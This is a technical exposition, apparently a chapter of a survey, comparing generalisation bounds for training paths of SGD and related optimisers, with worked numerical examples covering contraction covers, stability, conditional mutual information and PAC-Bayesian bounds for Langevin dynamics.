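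Choosing m = ⌈log(2Rn)/log(1/γ)⌉ makes the radius at most 1/(2n). For an L-Lipschitz loss, the covering lemma and the high-probability bound then give

R(ŵ) − R_S(ŵ) ≤ 4B √( m log 2 / n ) + B √( 8 log(2/ζ) / n ) + 2L/n.

Suppose α = 0.1 and β = η = R = L = B = 1, with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. Then γ² = 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. Since log(100,000) = 11.51 and log(1/γ) = 0.0527, their ratio is 218.5 and m = 219. The three terms are 0.220, 0.024 and 0.00004, so the bound is about 0.245.

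Some of this comes from loose constants. Subtracting B/2 from every loss leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged but halves the largest absolute loss, so Massart's lemma improves to B√(log N/(2n)). Sachs and colleagues use that constant elsewhere in their paper, and here it would lower the bound to 0.180. If the loss is also twice differentiable, γ can be the larger of |1 − αη| and |1 − βη|, which is 0.9 instead of 0.949. That halves m to 110, and the two changes together give 0.135. Foster and colleagues use a larger set, in which the algorithm may train on any n of the 2n examples. With the original constants, that set would raise the bound to about 0.73.

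### Every iterate of the path

We can cover a whole path of T iterates by applying the same argument to each iterate separately. At step k, 2^m balls are enough to cover the models that the 2^n mixtures produce, or 2^k balls if k is smaller than m. The union of all the paths therefore needs at most T·2^m balls, and the logarithm in the bound grows from m log 2 to m log 2 + log T.

The expectation bound already covers paths. The high-probability bound is for one output, but we can extend it to paths by applying it to the algorithm that trains on S and returns the iterate with the largest gap. Nobody can run this algorithm, because it needs the expected risk, but the theorem only requires a function from samples to models. The algorithm's possible outputs all lie in the union of the paths, and its gap is the worst-case gap over the path.

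In the example, contraction leaves 2^219 balls, compared with 2^50,000 possible paths in the count of memorisers. The length of the path still has little effect on the bound. Making 100 passes over the data, or 5 million steps, raises the logarithm from 152 to 167 and the bound from 0.245 to 0.256.

### Examples that the model hardly depends on

Park and colleagues had used a different cover, made of all models that SGD can reach from zero weights in exactly m steps. There are at most n^m of them, since each step can use any example. This gives

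(Bm + 1)/n + B √( (m log n + log(2/ζ)) / (2n) )

as a bound on the absolute gap of every iterate from step m onwards, for all starting points and all visiting orders at once. Sachs and colleagues point out that they remove a factor of log n. Their constants are larger, though. With the numbers above, and weights no longer than 1, the older bound is 0.158. Comparing only the leading terms, the newer one becomes smaller at about 4 billion examples.

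The bound is much smaller when the starting point and the order of the examples are fixed in advance. The final model is then within 1/(2Ln) of a model computed from the last m examples alone. The remaining examples, at least n − m of them, were not used to compute that second model, so they can serve as its test set. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of (Bm + 1)/n + B√(log(2/ζ)/(2n)), which is 0.0105 in the example. To cover the whole path, one can split the failure probability among the 5 million iterates.

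| Argument | Models covered | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged samples, 2^m balls | Final model | 0.245 |
| Exchanged samples, T·2^m balls | All 5 million iterates | 0.256 |
| Models reachable in m steps, n^m balls | Iterates from step 219, any start and order | 0.158 |
| Untouched examples as a test set | Final model | 0.0105 |
| Untouched examples as a test set | All 5 million iterates | 0.018 |
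| Stability of the exact minimiser | Minimiser of the empirical risk | 0.016 |

The last row, 4L²/(ζαn), is a known result that Sachs and colleagues quote for comparison. So for strongly convex losses, where the contraction argument is cleanest, algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity gives the weakest bound in the table, and its appeal is that the proof is short.

Covers are more useful when the loss is not convex. Park and colleagues extend their cover to losses made of P strongly convex pieces, which replaces log n with log(nP). They give a one-dimensional example with two valleys in which changing a single training example moves the end point for half of all starting points, however large n is. Arguments that require a stable output fail on this example, but the covering bound still tends to zero. Any smooth loss can be approximated by such pieces, but P may have to be exponential in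 the number of weights, and then the bound is no better than the one from crudely covering the whole parameter space.

### Compression schemes by counting

Contraction makes the final model depend almost entirely on m examples. A k-compression scheme first selects k of its n training examples and then computes the model entirely from those k. A nearest-neighbour classifier that stores only k examples works this way.

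Every model in Ŵ then comes from some k of the 2n examples, so Ŵ has at most "2n choose k" members, which is at most (2en/k)^k. Massart's lemma, with the sharper constant and losses in [0, 1], gives

Rad_S(Ŵ) ≤ √( k log(2en/k) / (2n) ).

For k = 100 and n = 50,000, this is 0.089. The expected gap is at most 0.178, and with 95% confidence the gap is at most 0.380. The count is the same for every pair of samples, so the bound needs no essential supremum. The bound is larger for 100 stored examples than for 219 SGD steps because the scheme may choose its examples after seeing the data, while SGD with a fixed order can only choose between the two members of each pair.

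### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, start from the same 2n examples and the same random signs. They ask how much someone who knows all 2n examples could learn from the trained model about which of them were used. Their measure is the mutual information between the model and the signs, given the examples:

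CMI = I( A(S_ε) ; ε | S, S′ ),

where A(S_ε) is the algorithm's output. It is 0 if the output does not depend on the data, and n log 2 if the output reveals every choice. For losses in [0, 1], the expected gap is at most √(2 CMI/n).

If we know only that Ŵ has at most N members, the two methods give the same bound. The information is at most log N, so Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound is √(2 log N/n), which equals twice the Rademacher bound √(log N/(2n)). For the compression scheme above, both methods give 0.178.

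The two differ when more is known, because the Rademacher complexity depends on losses while CMI depends on the model itself. The learner that errs at reflections reveals its whole training sample to anyone who tests it on them, so its CMI is n log 2. This gives a bound of 1.18, while the Rademacher complexity gives 0. Steinke and Zakynthinou also define an "evaluated" version of CMI that takes the losses into account, and it is also 0 here. CMI can also be large for SGD with contraction, because in exact arithmetic the final weights can carry a tiny trace of every example, enough to reveal all the signs, whereas a cover ignores differences that small.

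Adding random noise to an algorithm's weights favours CMI because the algorithm then reveals less about its data. The noise doesn't help the Rademacher argument, which fixes it beforehand so that all the mixtures share it. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the distribution of the output, gives a direct bound on CMI. With a privacy parameter of 0.1, the expected gap is at most 0.1. Sachs and colleagues suspect that information-theoretic tools suit such algorithms better, but leave the general comparison open.

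CMI is an average, so it is insensitive to rare failures. Steinke and Zakynthinou give the example of an algorithm that overfits completely with probability p and otherwise returns a fixed model. Its CMI is about pn, so a CMI bound cannot guarantee a failure probability below CMI/n. The Rademacher version gives a high-probability guarantee, but requires taking the worst case over samples. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (2026) uses the same pair of samples but replaces mutual information with another measure of dependence on the signs, on the grounds that dependence between the data and the weights is hard to estimate in over-parameterised models.

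### Applying the bound to a neural network

The bound of Sachs and colleagues has no separate information term, which is an advantage over several bounds based on fractal dimension. But one cannot evaluate it by experiment. Computing Ŵ for a single pair of samples would take 2^n training runs, and the high-probability version also needs the worst pair that the unknown distribution could produce. A useful bound therefore has to come from a proof about the algorithm.

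That proof cannot rely on contraction for an ordinary deep network. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight vector but not the function. If the original weights are a minimum of the loss, so are the swapped ones. Gradient descent started at either point stays there, so the distance between the two runs never shrinks.

Nearby points need not converge either. A gradient step multiplies small differences by approximately I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so it shrinks all of them only if every eigenvalue of H lies strictly between 0 and 2/η. Networks often train with the largest eigenvalue close to 2/η, which is called the edge of stability, and *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) predicts chaotic motion there.

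Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested this directly. They copied a network during training, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both on identical batches. When the change came early in training, the two networks reliably ended in different low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight line between them. Contraction would have brought them back together. Using wider networks and raising the step size more slowly at the start reduced the effect but did not remove it.

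The divergence was not exponential, however, and the sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. A contraction argument might therefore still work for fine-tuning or the late part of a run. It would require showing that distances shrink within each low-loss region, and then counting the regions that the 2^n mixtures can reach.

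## Showing that the path barely moves when examples change

Contraction requires updates that pull separate runs together, and updates in deep networks do not reliably do this. Stability is a weaker condition. It requires only that replacing one training example changes the result slightly, even if the two runs never converge to each other. The exchange step of the classical proof then still holds, up to a small error.

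### Stability of a single model

Let w_S be the model that an algorithm returns on the sample S. The algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter γ if any two samples S and S̄ that differ in one example satisfy

|ℓ(w_S, z) − ℓ(w_S̄, z)| ≤ γ for every example z.

The expected gap is then at most γ. Take a fresh example z_i′, and let S^i be the sample S with z_i′ in place of z_i. Both examples have the same distribution, so exchanging them and retraining does not change the expectation, and E ℓ(w_S, z_i′) = E ℓ(w_{S^i}, z_i). The left side is the average risk of w_S. Hence

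E[ R(w_S) − R_S(w_S) ] = (1/n) Σ_i E[ ℓ(w_{S^i}, z_i) − ℓ(w_S, z_i) ] ≤ γ.

Each term compares the loss on z_i when the training sample excludes z_i with the loss when it includes z_i. For the model that memorises coin flips, these losses can differ by 1, so γ = 1. The bound is then useless, as it should be, because memorising past flips doesn't help predict new ones.

McDiarmid's inequality gives a version that holds with high probability. Replacing one example moves R(w_S) by at most γ and R_S(w_S) by at most γ + B/n, so with probability at least 1 − ζ,

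R(w_S) − R_S(w_S) ≤ γ + (2γn + B) √( log(1/ζ) / (2n) ).

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved a bound of this form in 2002. With B = 1, n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, it gives 0.016 for γ = 1/n and about 2.5 for γ = 1/√n. In the second case, more data would not help.

### Stability of a set

Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, extended the idea to sets that depend on the sample. The sets W_S are β-stable if, whenever S and S̄ differ in one example, every model w in W_S has a counterpart v in W_S̄ with

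|ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(v, z)| ≤ β for every example z.

A fixed set has β = 0, and when each set contains a single model, the definition reduces to uniform stability. The hundredth iterate of one run can be matched with any iterate of the other. So if changing an example only makes training follow the same route faster or slower, the two paths can stay close as sets even though the iterates at each step differ.

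Foster and colleagues keep the mixed sample S_ε of the corrected exchange step, which takes z_i′ wherever ε_i = −1, and build it into a modified Rademacher complexity,

Rad°(W) = E sup_{w ∈ W_{S_ε}} (1/n) Σ_i ε_i ℓ(w, z_i′),

where the expectation covers both samples and the signs. By the symmetry between the two samples, E G_S(W_S) ≤ 2 Rad°(W) for any algorithm, stable or not.

The sum adds the losses on examples of S′ outside the training sample and subtracts the losses on those inside it. If W_S contains a single model, Rad° is therefore exactly half the expected gap, and the inequality becomes an equality that holds for every algorithm and does not explain the gap. To get a number, one has to bound Rad° another way, for example by enlarging W_{S_ε} until it no longer depends on the signs, as Sachs and colleagues do.

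Stability enters when Foster and colleagues pass from expectation to high probability. For losses in [0, 1] and β-stable sets, they prove that with probability at least 1 − ζ,

G_S(W_S) ≤ 2 Rad°(W) + (1 + 2βn) √( log(1/ζ) / (2n) ).

Replacing one example changes the empirical risk of each model by at most 1/n. It also changes the set of models, and moving from a model in the old set to its counterpart in the new one changes the risk and the empirical risk by at most β each. The worst-case gap between the two therefore changes by at most 1/n + 2β, and McDiarmid's inequality gives the last term. Sachs and colleagues had to take the worst case over pairs of samples here. Stability allows an average instead, but β must be well below 1/√n.

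A second bound in the same theorem avoids Rademacher complexity. It uses the diameter of W_S, which is the range of losses within the set, averaged over the training examples and taken for the worst sample. If the diameter is Δ, the gap is at most

√e (Δ + β) + 4 √( (1/n + 2β) log(6/ζ) ).

A whole training path usually has a large diameter, because the loss starts high and ends low. For the late part of a run, with Δ = 0.01, β = 1/n and the usual 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.084.

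### Bagging

Bagging shows that a hypothesis set can be stable even when the algorithm that produces its members is unstable. It trains k models, each on a random subsample of p examples, and averages their predictions. Foster and colleagues let the user choose the weights of the average after training, on the same data and by any method, as long as no weight exceeds C/k. The hypothesis set W_S contains all such averages.

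Each training example appears in about a fraction p/n of the subsamples. Replacing it changes only the models trained on those subsamples, which together have weight at most about Cp/n. If predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the loss changes no faster than the prediction, β is therefore at most about Cp/n, however unstable the base algorithm is. Every average that the 2n examples can produce is a weighted average of at most (2n choose p) base models. Averaging does not raise Rademacher complexity, so a Massart-type bound limits the complexity to √(2p log(4n)/n).

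The resulting bound tends to zero if p grows more slowly than √n and k grows faster than p. With n = 50,000, C = 2, 95% confidence and very many subsamples, the bound is 0.24 for subsamples of 5 examples and 0.73 for subsamples of 20. If the base algorithm is itself stable, with parameter 1/p, the bound for subsamples of 20 falls to 0.23. Ordinary stability could not give such a bound, because the choice of weights may be unstable.

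### Averaging over the order of the batches

In the definition of hypothesis set stability, S determines W_S. To cover randomised algorithms, Foster and colleagues fix the random seed and require stability for every seed in some set of high probability. Bagging meets this condition because most seeds spread the examples evenly over the subsamples.

SGD on a non-convex loss may not meet this condition for any seed. Every batch order puts some example first, and if that example changes, the two runs separate at the first step and the rest of training can amplify the difference. Averaging over orders helps because a given example is unlikely to come early. If each step draws one of the n examples at random, the chance that a given example has appeared by step t is at most t/n. Hardt, Recht and Singer based their 2016 stability bounds for SGD on this observation.

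The 0–1 loss causes another difficulty because two models' losses on an example differ by either 0 or 1, so a β below 1 would require a counterpart with identical losses on every possible example. Averaging over the optimiser's randomness can give differences between 0 and 1.

Tuci and colleagues therefore define random set stability. Write U for the optimiser's randomness and W_{S,U} for the path. Because the path changes with U, one cannot fix a model on it and then average over U. The definition instead uses a selection rule, which picks one model w from each path and may look at S to do so. For any such rule there must be a matching rule that picks a counterpart v from the path W_{S̄,U} on another sample, such that

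E_U |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(v, z)| ≤ J β_n

for every example z and any two samples S and S̄ that differ in J examples. Both runs use the same U, so for SGD they visit the same positions in the sample in the same order.

### Replacing one block at a time

The central lemma of Tuci and colleagues bounds the expected worst-case gap by the Rademacher complexity of the path itself, with no mixed samples. The proof divides the training sample into K blocks of J examples, so that n = JK. Let w* be the model on W_{S,U} with the largest gap. The second sample S′ is independent of S and U, so

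E G_S(W_{S,U}) = (1/K) Σ_k E (1/J) Σ_{i in block k} [ ℓ(w*, z_i′) − ℓ(w*, z_i) ].

Exchanging z_i with z_i′ would alter the path, because z_i is in the training sample. So for each k, we replace block k with J new examples from a third sample, call the result S_k, and train again with the same U. By stability, the new path contains a counterpart v_k whose loss on any one example differs from that of w* by at most Jβ_n on average. Each term of the sum contains two losses, so replacing w* with v_k changes each term by at most 2Jβ_n on average.

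The model v_k still depends on the old block, because w* does. But the path on which v_k lies depends only on S_k and U. Taking the supremum over that path can only raise the expression, and gives

E G_S(W_{S,U}) ≤ 2Jβ_n + (1/K) Σ_k E sup_{w ∈ W_{S_k,U}} (1/J) Σ_{i in block k} [ ℓ(w, z_i′) − ℓ(w, z_i) ].

For i in block k, neither z_i nor z_i′ is in S_k. Exchanging them now flips a sign and leaves the path alone, so the classical argument works on the J examples of the block. Every block gives the same value. If S̃ is a sample of J examples independent of S and U, the result is

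**E G_S(W_{S,U}) ≤ 2 E Rad_S̃(W_{S,U}) + 2Jβ_n.**

Each block acts as a test set for a run that did not train on it. This is similar to cross-validation, except that the extra runs take place only in the proof.

The block size J can be chosen freely. With J = 1 and a single model, the complexity is 0 and the bound is 2β_n, twice the standard stability bound. With J = 1 and a longer path, the complexity is half the average range of the loss along the path on one fresh example, so the bound is that average range plus 2β_n. With J = n and a fixed hypothesis set, β_n = 0 and the lemma becomes the classical symmetrisation lemma.

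Intermediate block sizes are what make the lemma useful for a path. For T iterates, Massart's lemma with its sharper constant bounds the right-hand side by

2B √( log T / (2J) ) + 2Jβ_n.

Small blocks make the first term large, and large blocks make the second term large. The best J is of order β_n^(−2/3), and the bound is then

3 (B² β_n log T)^(1/3).

With B = 1, T = 500, n = 50,000 and β_n = 1/n, the best choice is about 40 blocks of 1,250 examples, which gives a bound of 0.100 + 0.050 = 0.150. For 500 models fixed in advance, the classical bound on the expected worst-case gap is 0.016. The first bound is larger because it shrinks as n^(−1/3), which is 0.027 at this sample size, while the classical bound shrinks as n^(−1/2), which is 0.0045.

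The lemma bounds only an average over samples. If the path is β-stable for every U, we can add the McDiarmid term of Foster and colleagues, which increases the bound by 0.016 when β = 1/n.

### How small β_n can be

Tuci and colleagues derive random set stability from the stability of single iterates. Suppose that replacing one example moves the k-th iterate by at most δ_k on average, and that the loss is L-Lipschitz. Pairing the iterates at the same step of the two runs gives β_n ≤ L(δ_1 + … + δ_T). The sum appears because the selection rule may pick any step, so the bound must cover the average of the largest movement, which is at most the sum of the average movements.

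For smooth convex losses and a small enough step size, a gradient step never increases the distance between two weight vectors. The runs separate only when a batch contains the replaced example. With batches of b examples, that happens with probability b/n per step and adds at most 2ηL/b to the distance. So δ_k is at most 2ηLk/n, and the sum gives β_n ≤ ηL²T(T+1)/n. For T = 500 and n = 50,000, the factor T²/n is 5, so a bound that uses this β_n is vacuous unless η or L is tiny.

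The sum is unnecessary here because the bound on the distance, 2ηL/b times the number of batches so far that contained the replaced example, never decreases during training. Its value at the last step therefore bounds the distance at every step, which gives β_n ≤ 2ηL²T/n. This is smaller than the bound from the sum by a factor of about T/2, or 250 in the example.

The same shortcut works for the non-convex case that Tuci and colleagues analyse, in which SGD uses one example per step, keeps the weights within a ball of radius R, and takes steps of at most c/k. Let G be the smoothness constant of the loss, with c < 1/G. If the replaced example appears within the first t_0 steps, which has probability at most t_0/n, the distance can be as large as 2R. Otherwise the runs separate later, and the difference has less time to grow. Choosing t_0 to balance the two cases gives

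δ_k = (4R/(n−1)) · (L/(GR))^(1/(Gc+1)) · k^(Gc/(Gc+1)).

With L = R = G = 1 and c = 1/2, the sum over 500 steps gives β_n ≈ 0.24, which is useless. The last step alone gives 0.0006, and with that value the block lemma gives a bound of about 0.47.

These step sizes shrink much faster than those used in ordinary practice. With a constant step size, the argument allows the distance to grow by a factor of 1 + ηG at every step, and even with ηG = 0.1 this compounds to about 10^20 after 500 steps. Kwok and colleagues found that tiny early changes send networks to different low-loss regions, which suggests that real runs can also move far apart, not just that the bound is loose. Two such runs could still have similar losses or cover similar sets, but proving that would need a different argument. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* assumes random set stability for the set on which a chaotic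 optimiser settles, where matching iterates step by step would not work.

Leroux and colleagues say that stability bounds are the only currently known approach for optimisers such as Adam when one cannot control how much the path reveals about the data. But Tuci and colleagues prove an explicit β_n for projected SGD, not for Adam. For Adam, they estimate β_n from training runs, using a method they describe as optimistic.

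### Bounding one iterate at a time

If every iterate is stable, we can bound the whole path more simply by applying a high-probability stability bound to each of the T iterates with failure probability ζ/T. All T bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − ζ. This argument doesn't use Rademacher complexity, and the failure probability ζ/T adds only a logarithmic dependence on T.

The quality of the result depends on the stability bound. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, improved on McDiarmid's inequality with a bound of order √((γ + 1/n) log(1/ζ)). Their next paper, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), reduced this to order

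γ log n · log(n/ζ) + √( log(1/ζ) / n ).

*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) then removed another factor of log n. Little room for improvement remains, since *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves a lower bound of order γ + 1/√n for bounded losses. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) notes that high-probability bounds on the gap stop improving once γ falls below about B/√n.

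The union over iterates gives a better rate than the block lemma. If γ and β_n are both 1/n, its bound shrinks as n^(−1/2) up to logarithms, while the block lemma's shrinks as n^(−1/3).

Constants matter at realistic sample sizes, so the table compares the bounds for one pass over 50,000 examples in 500 shuffled batches of 100, with a smooth convex loss and L = B = 1. Each example is in exactly one batch, so replacing it moves every iterate by at most 2η/100, whatever the order, and both γ and β_n are at most 0.02η. The table uses the explicit constants that Foster and colleagues give for Feldman and Vondrák's two bounds. The union bounds hold with 95% confidence, while the block lemma bounds an expectation.

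| Step size η | γ and β_n | Block lemma | Union, McDiarmid | Union, 2018 bound | Union, 2019 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.103 | 0.469 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.323 | 0.202 | 0.272 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.695 | 1.93 | 0.845 | 44 |

The oldest method gives the smallest bound in the first two rows. The 2019 bound has the best rate of the three, but its constant of 47 and its logarithms multiply γ by about 22,000 here. Its stability term becomes smaller than McDiarmid's only at about 200 million examples. The block lemma gives the smallest bound once γ exceeds about 0.0006, where all the bounds are above 0.46.

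However, the union requires γ to hold for the batch order that the run actually used, because these high-probability theorems concern a fixed function of the sample. Shuffled passes over a convex problem satisfy this, because every order uses each example equally often. The non-convex SGD analysed above does not. Its average movement of 0.0006 is small only because the replaced example rarely comes early, and for a fixed order the first example can have an influence that does not shrink with n. The theorems still apply to the loss averaged over orders, but they then bound the average gap at step k over many runs, not the largest gap within one run.

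The block lemma allows stability on average, so it covers this case, though only in expectation. It also applies to continuous-time paths, which have infinitely many iterates, so a cover has to replace the count. It would still apply if the paths were close only as sets, but Tuci and colleagues' proofs for specific algorithms do not use this generality because they match iterates step by step.

### A certificate from the training run

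For deep networks the missing ingredient is a small, proven stability parameter. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, proposes to obtain one by tracking predictions instead of weights. Let Δ_t be the distance between the predictions of two runs that share their randomness but differ in one example. Suppose that

Δ_{t+1} ≤ a_t Δ_t + b_t,

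where a_t measures how far step t amplifies an existing difference and b_t is the difference that the replaced example adds. Starting from Δ_0 = 0 and applying this repeatedly gives

Δ_T ≤ Σ_t b_t · a_{t+1} · a_{t+2} ⋯ a_{T−1}.

The right-hand side is Katende's certificate. The convex calculation above has the same form, with a_t = 1 and b_t = 2ηL/b whenever the batch contains the replaced example.

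The certificate, averaged over the optimiser's randomness and taken for the worst replacement, bounds the expected gap of the final model. Katende does not bound the whole path, but the recursion also bounds the difference at every earlier step. The average of the largest of these bounds would serve as a β_n in the block lemma. Making the certificate valid for a network is harder. Katende suggests estimating a_t from derivatives of the update along the run, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on a_t for every possible replacement.

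Katende also proves that some models that fit their training data exactly have a small excess risk, meaning that their risk is close to the best possible, although no certificate of this kind can be small. This is expected with noisy labels, because the gap of such a model cannot vanish, as in the regression example of Negrea and colleagues, and a stability bound cannot be smaller than the gap. The example therefore shows that a model can have low excess risk without a small stability bound, but it does not show that stability fails to explain a small gap.

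The experiments use only synthetic linear regression, with 256 examples and 512 features. Raising the step size of gradient descent from 0.05 to 0.40 increased the certificate eightfold, from 0.0056 to 0.0448, while the test error rose only from 0.06044 to 0.06045. Adam's certificate and test error were both much larger, but Katende did not tune its step size. In the gradient descent runs, the training error stayed at about 0.065, close to the noise variance of 0.0625, so these models had not fitted their training data exactly, as the theory assumes.

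## Adding a term for how much the path reveals about the data

The classical theorem holds for a training path that is independent of S, such as one produced by training on an unrelated sample. The path's Rademacher complexity on S then bounds its worst-case gap, as it would for any fixed set. A path trained on S depends on S, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Its Rademacher complexity on S still gives a bound, without any stability assumption, if we add a term for how strongly the path depends on the sample.

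### From an independent path to the real one

Call a sample S and a path W a bad pair if G_S(W) exceeds 2 Rad_S(W) + 3B √( log(1/ζ′) / (2n) ). When W is independent of S, a bad pair has probability at most ζ′. Total mutual information measures how far dependence can raise such a probability:

I_∞(S, W_S) = log sup_A [ P((S, W_S) ∈ A) / P((S, W̃) ∈ A) ],

where W̃ is the path of a separate run on another sample and A ranges over all events. In real training, a bad pair therefore has probability at most ζ′ exp(I_∞). Setting ζ′ = ζ exp(−I_∞) makes this equal to ζ, so with probability at least 1 − ζ,

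G_S(W_S) ≤ 2 Rad_S(W_S) + 3B √( (I_∞(S, W_S) + log(1/ζ)) / (2n) ).

The trajectory bounds that Leroux and colleagues collect from earlier work also end in this term. Because I_∞ takes the worst case over all events, a few unusual samples can make it large for all samples.

### A prior on sets of models

PAC-Bayesian theory replaces the worst case with a quantity specific to the training run. It normally compares two distributions over single models: a prior π, chosen without looking at the sample S, and a posterior ρ_S, the distribution of the trained model given S. Dupuis and colleagues apply the theory to distributions over sets of models, so each draw is a whole path. For SGD, ρ_S is the distribution of the path when S is fixed and the batch order is random.

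The density ratio (dρ_S/dπ)(W) compares how likely the path W is under the two distributions. The average of its logarithm over the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(ρ_S ‖ π) = E_{W∼ρ_S} log (dρ_S/dπ)(W).

It is 0 when the two distributions agree, and infinite when training can produce paths that the prior rules out.

The proof begins with a number λ > 0 and the function Φ(W, S) = λ [ G_S(W) − 2 Rad_S(W) ]. Dividing by the density ratio turns an average over the posterior into an average over the prior:

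E_S E_{W∼ρ_S} [ exp(Φ(W, S)) / (dρ_S/dπ)(W) ] ≤ E_S E_{W∼π} exp(Φ(W, S)).

Call the right-hand side M. By Markov's inequality, the quantity in brackets exceeds M/ζ with probability at most ζ. Taking logarithms, we get

Φ(W, S) ≤ log (dρ_S/dπ)(W) + log(1/ζ) + log M

with probability at least 1 − ζ over the sample and the path.

It remains to bound M, and here the classical proof works again, because a path drawn from the prior is independent of S. We can fix W and average over S first. Symmetrisation shows that Φ has mean at most 0, and replacing one example changes it by at most 3λB/n. The exponential form of McDiarmid's inequality then gives M ≤ exp(9λ²B²/(8n)). Dividing by λ gives the single-draw form of the theorem, which the literature calls disintegrated:

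G_S(W) ≤ 2 Rad_S(W) + [ log (dρ_S/dπ)(W) + log(1/ζ) ] / λ + 9λB²/(8n).

The averaged form holds with probability at least 1 − ζ over the sample alone:

E_{W∼ρ_S} G_S(W) ≤ 2 E_{W∼ρ_S} Rad_S(W) + [ KL(ρ_S ‖ π) + log(1/ζ) ] / λ + 9λB²/(8n).

Its proof differs in one step. For each sample S, Jensen's inequality gives E_{W∼ρ_S} Φ ≤ KL(ρ_S ‖ π) + log E_{W∼π} exp(Φ). Markov's inequality then applies to the last expectation.

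Someone who has trained only once needs the single-draw form, because the averaged form describes the mean over many runs on the same data. However, the averaged form holds for all posteriors at once, so one can choose the training algorithm after seeing the sample. Dupuis and colleagues know of no single-draw form that allows this.

The prior π may depend on the unknown data distribution but not on S. The average of KL(ρ_S ‖ π) is smallest when π is the distribution of a path trained on a fresh sample. With this prior, the average equals the ordinary mutual information between sample and path, and the log density ratio never exceeds I_∞. Nobody can compute this prior, so a numerical bound needs a simpler one.

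The same change of measure extends the lower bound for fixed sets to training paths, at the cost of a similar dependence term.

### What a given amount of dependence costs

Let A be the sum of the dependence term and log(1/ζ). The best λ is √(8nA/9)/B, which makes the last two terms of either bound add up to B√(9A/(2n)). With B = 1 and n = 50,000, these two terms total 0.095 for A = 100 and reach 1 near A = 11,100.

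To see how much dependence that allows, suppose training can return only one of N paths listed in advance. With a uniform prior over the list, the density ratio is at most N, so A is at most log N + log(1/ζ). At 95% confidence, A = 100 allows about 140 bits of choice among paths, and A = 11,100 allows about 16,000 bits, or a third of a bit per training example. By comparison, ten million weights in 32-bit precision occupy 320 million bits.

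The theorem holds for one λ at a time, and each λ has its own set of samples on which the bound fails. The KL divergence depends on S, so the best λ is unknown until the sample is drawn, and choosing λ then could select a value for which the bound fails on that sample. Guessing λ beforehand can loosen the bound. If λ is set for A = 100 and A turns out to be 1,000, the added term is 0.52, compared with 0.30 for the best λ.

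A small grid solves most of this problem. Six values of λ, each double the one before, come within 6% of the best bound for every A between 3 and 11,100. Splitting the failure probability among them adds log 6, or 1.8, to A. For A = 100, the cost rises from 0.095 to at most 0.102. Dupuis and colleagues give a closed formula instead, with 6B in place of 3B, which roughly doubles the cost. (They word their bounds for Langevin dynamics as holding "for all λ" at once, but the theorem behind them does not justify this.)

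For a path of T iterates, with T fixed in advance, a more direct argument gives a smaller bound. Under the prior, Hoeffding's lemma applies to each iterate separately, so the average of exp(λ G_S(W)) is at most T exp(λ²B²/(8n)). With the best λ, the whole bound is

B √( (A + log T) / (2n) ).

For A = 100 and 500 iterates, this is 0.033, while the Rademacher version gives 0.016 + 0.095 = 0.111. The Rademacher version is still useful for continuous-time paths, which have infinitely many points.

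Both versions are consistent with the model that memorises coin flips, whose Rademacher complexity is 0 and whose gap is 1/2. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, almost every sample produces a different memoriser. Any prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them, so the KL divergence is infinite with probability 1. Even a prior chosen with knowledge of the inputs would have to allow for 2^50,000 labellings. The KL divergence would then average at least n log 2, or about 34,700, which adds 1.77 to the Rademacher bound. An infinite term does not imply a large gap, because the term is also infinite for the learner that errs only at reflections of its training inputs, whose gap is 0.

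### Langevin dynamics

An optimiser that adds enough noise to its steps hides much of what it has learned from the data. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) takes the steps

w_{k+1} = w_k − η g_k + √(2η/β) ε_k,

where g_k is the batch gradient and ε_k a standard Gaussian vector. A larger β means less noise.

Take as prior a random walk with the same noise and no gradient. At each step, the posterior and the prior then add Gaussian noise of the same variance, 2η/β, but their means differ by ηg_k. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance, which here is βη‖g_k‖²/4. Summing over the steps gives

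KL(ρ_S ‖ π) ≤ (β/4) Σ_k η E‖g_k‖².

In continuous time, Girsanov's theorem gives the same formula with an integral in place of the sum. Dupuis and colleagues combine the discrete version with a count of the iterates. For the best λ, they bound the average over the noise of the worst-case gap by

2B √( 2 [ KL + log(T/ζ) ] / n ).

If no gradient is longer than L, the KL divergence is at most βL²ηT/4. We can calculate this bound before training and so set λ in advance. The next table uses 500 steps of size 0.1, L = B = 1, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. The direct argument with Hoeffding's lemma gives exactly a quarter of the published bound.

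| β | KL divergence, at most | Published bound | Direct argument | Standard deviation of the total noise in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 6,250 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | 625,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.045 |

In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a common initialisation gives the weights a standard deviation of about 0.045. The noise is that small only in the last row, where both bounds are vacuous. Gradients much shorter than L would help, because the KL divergence depends on their squared length.

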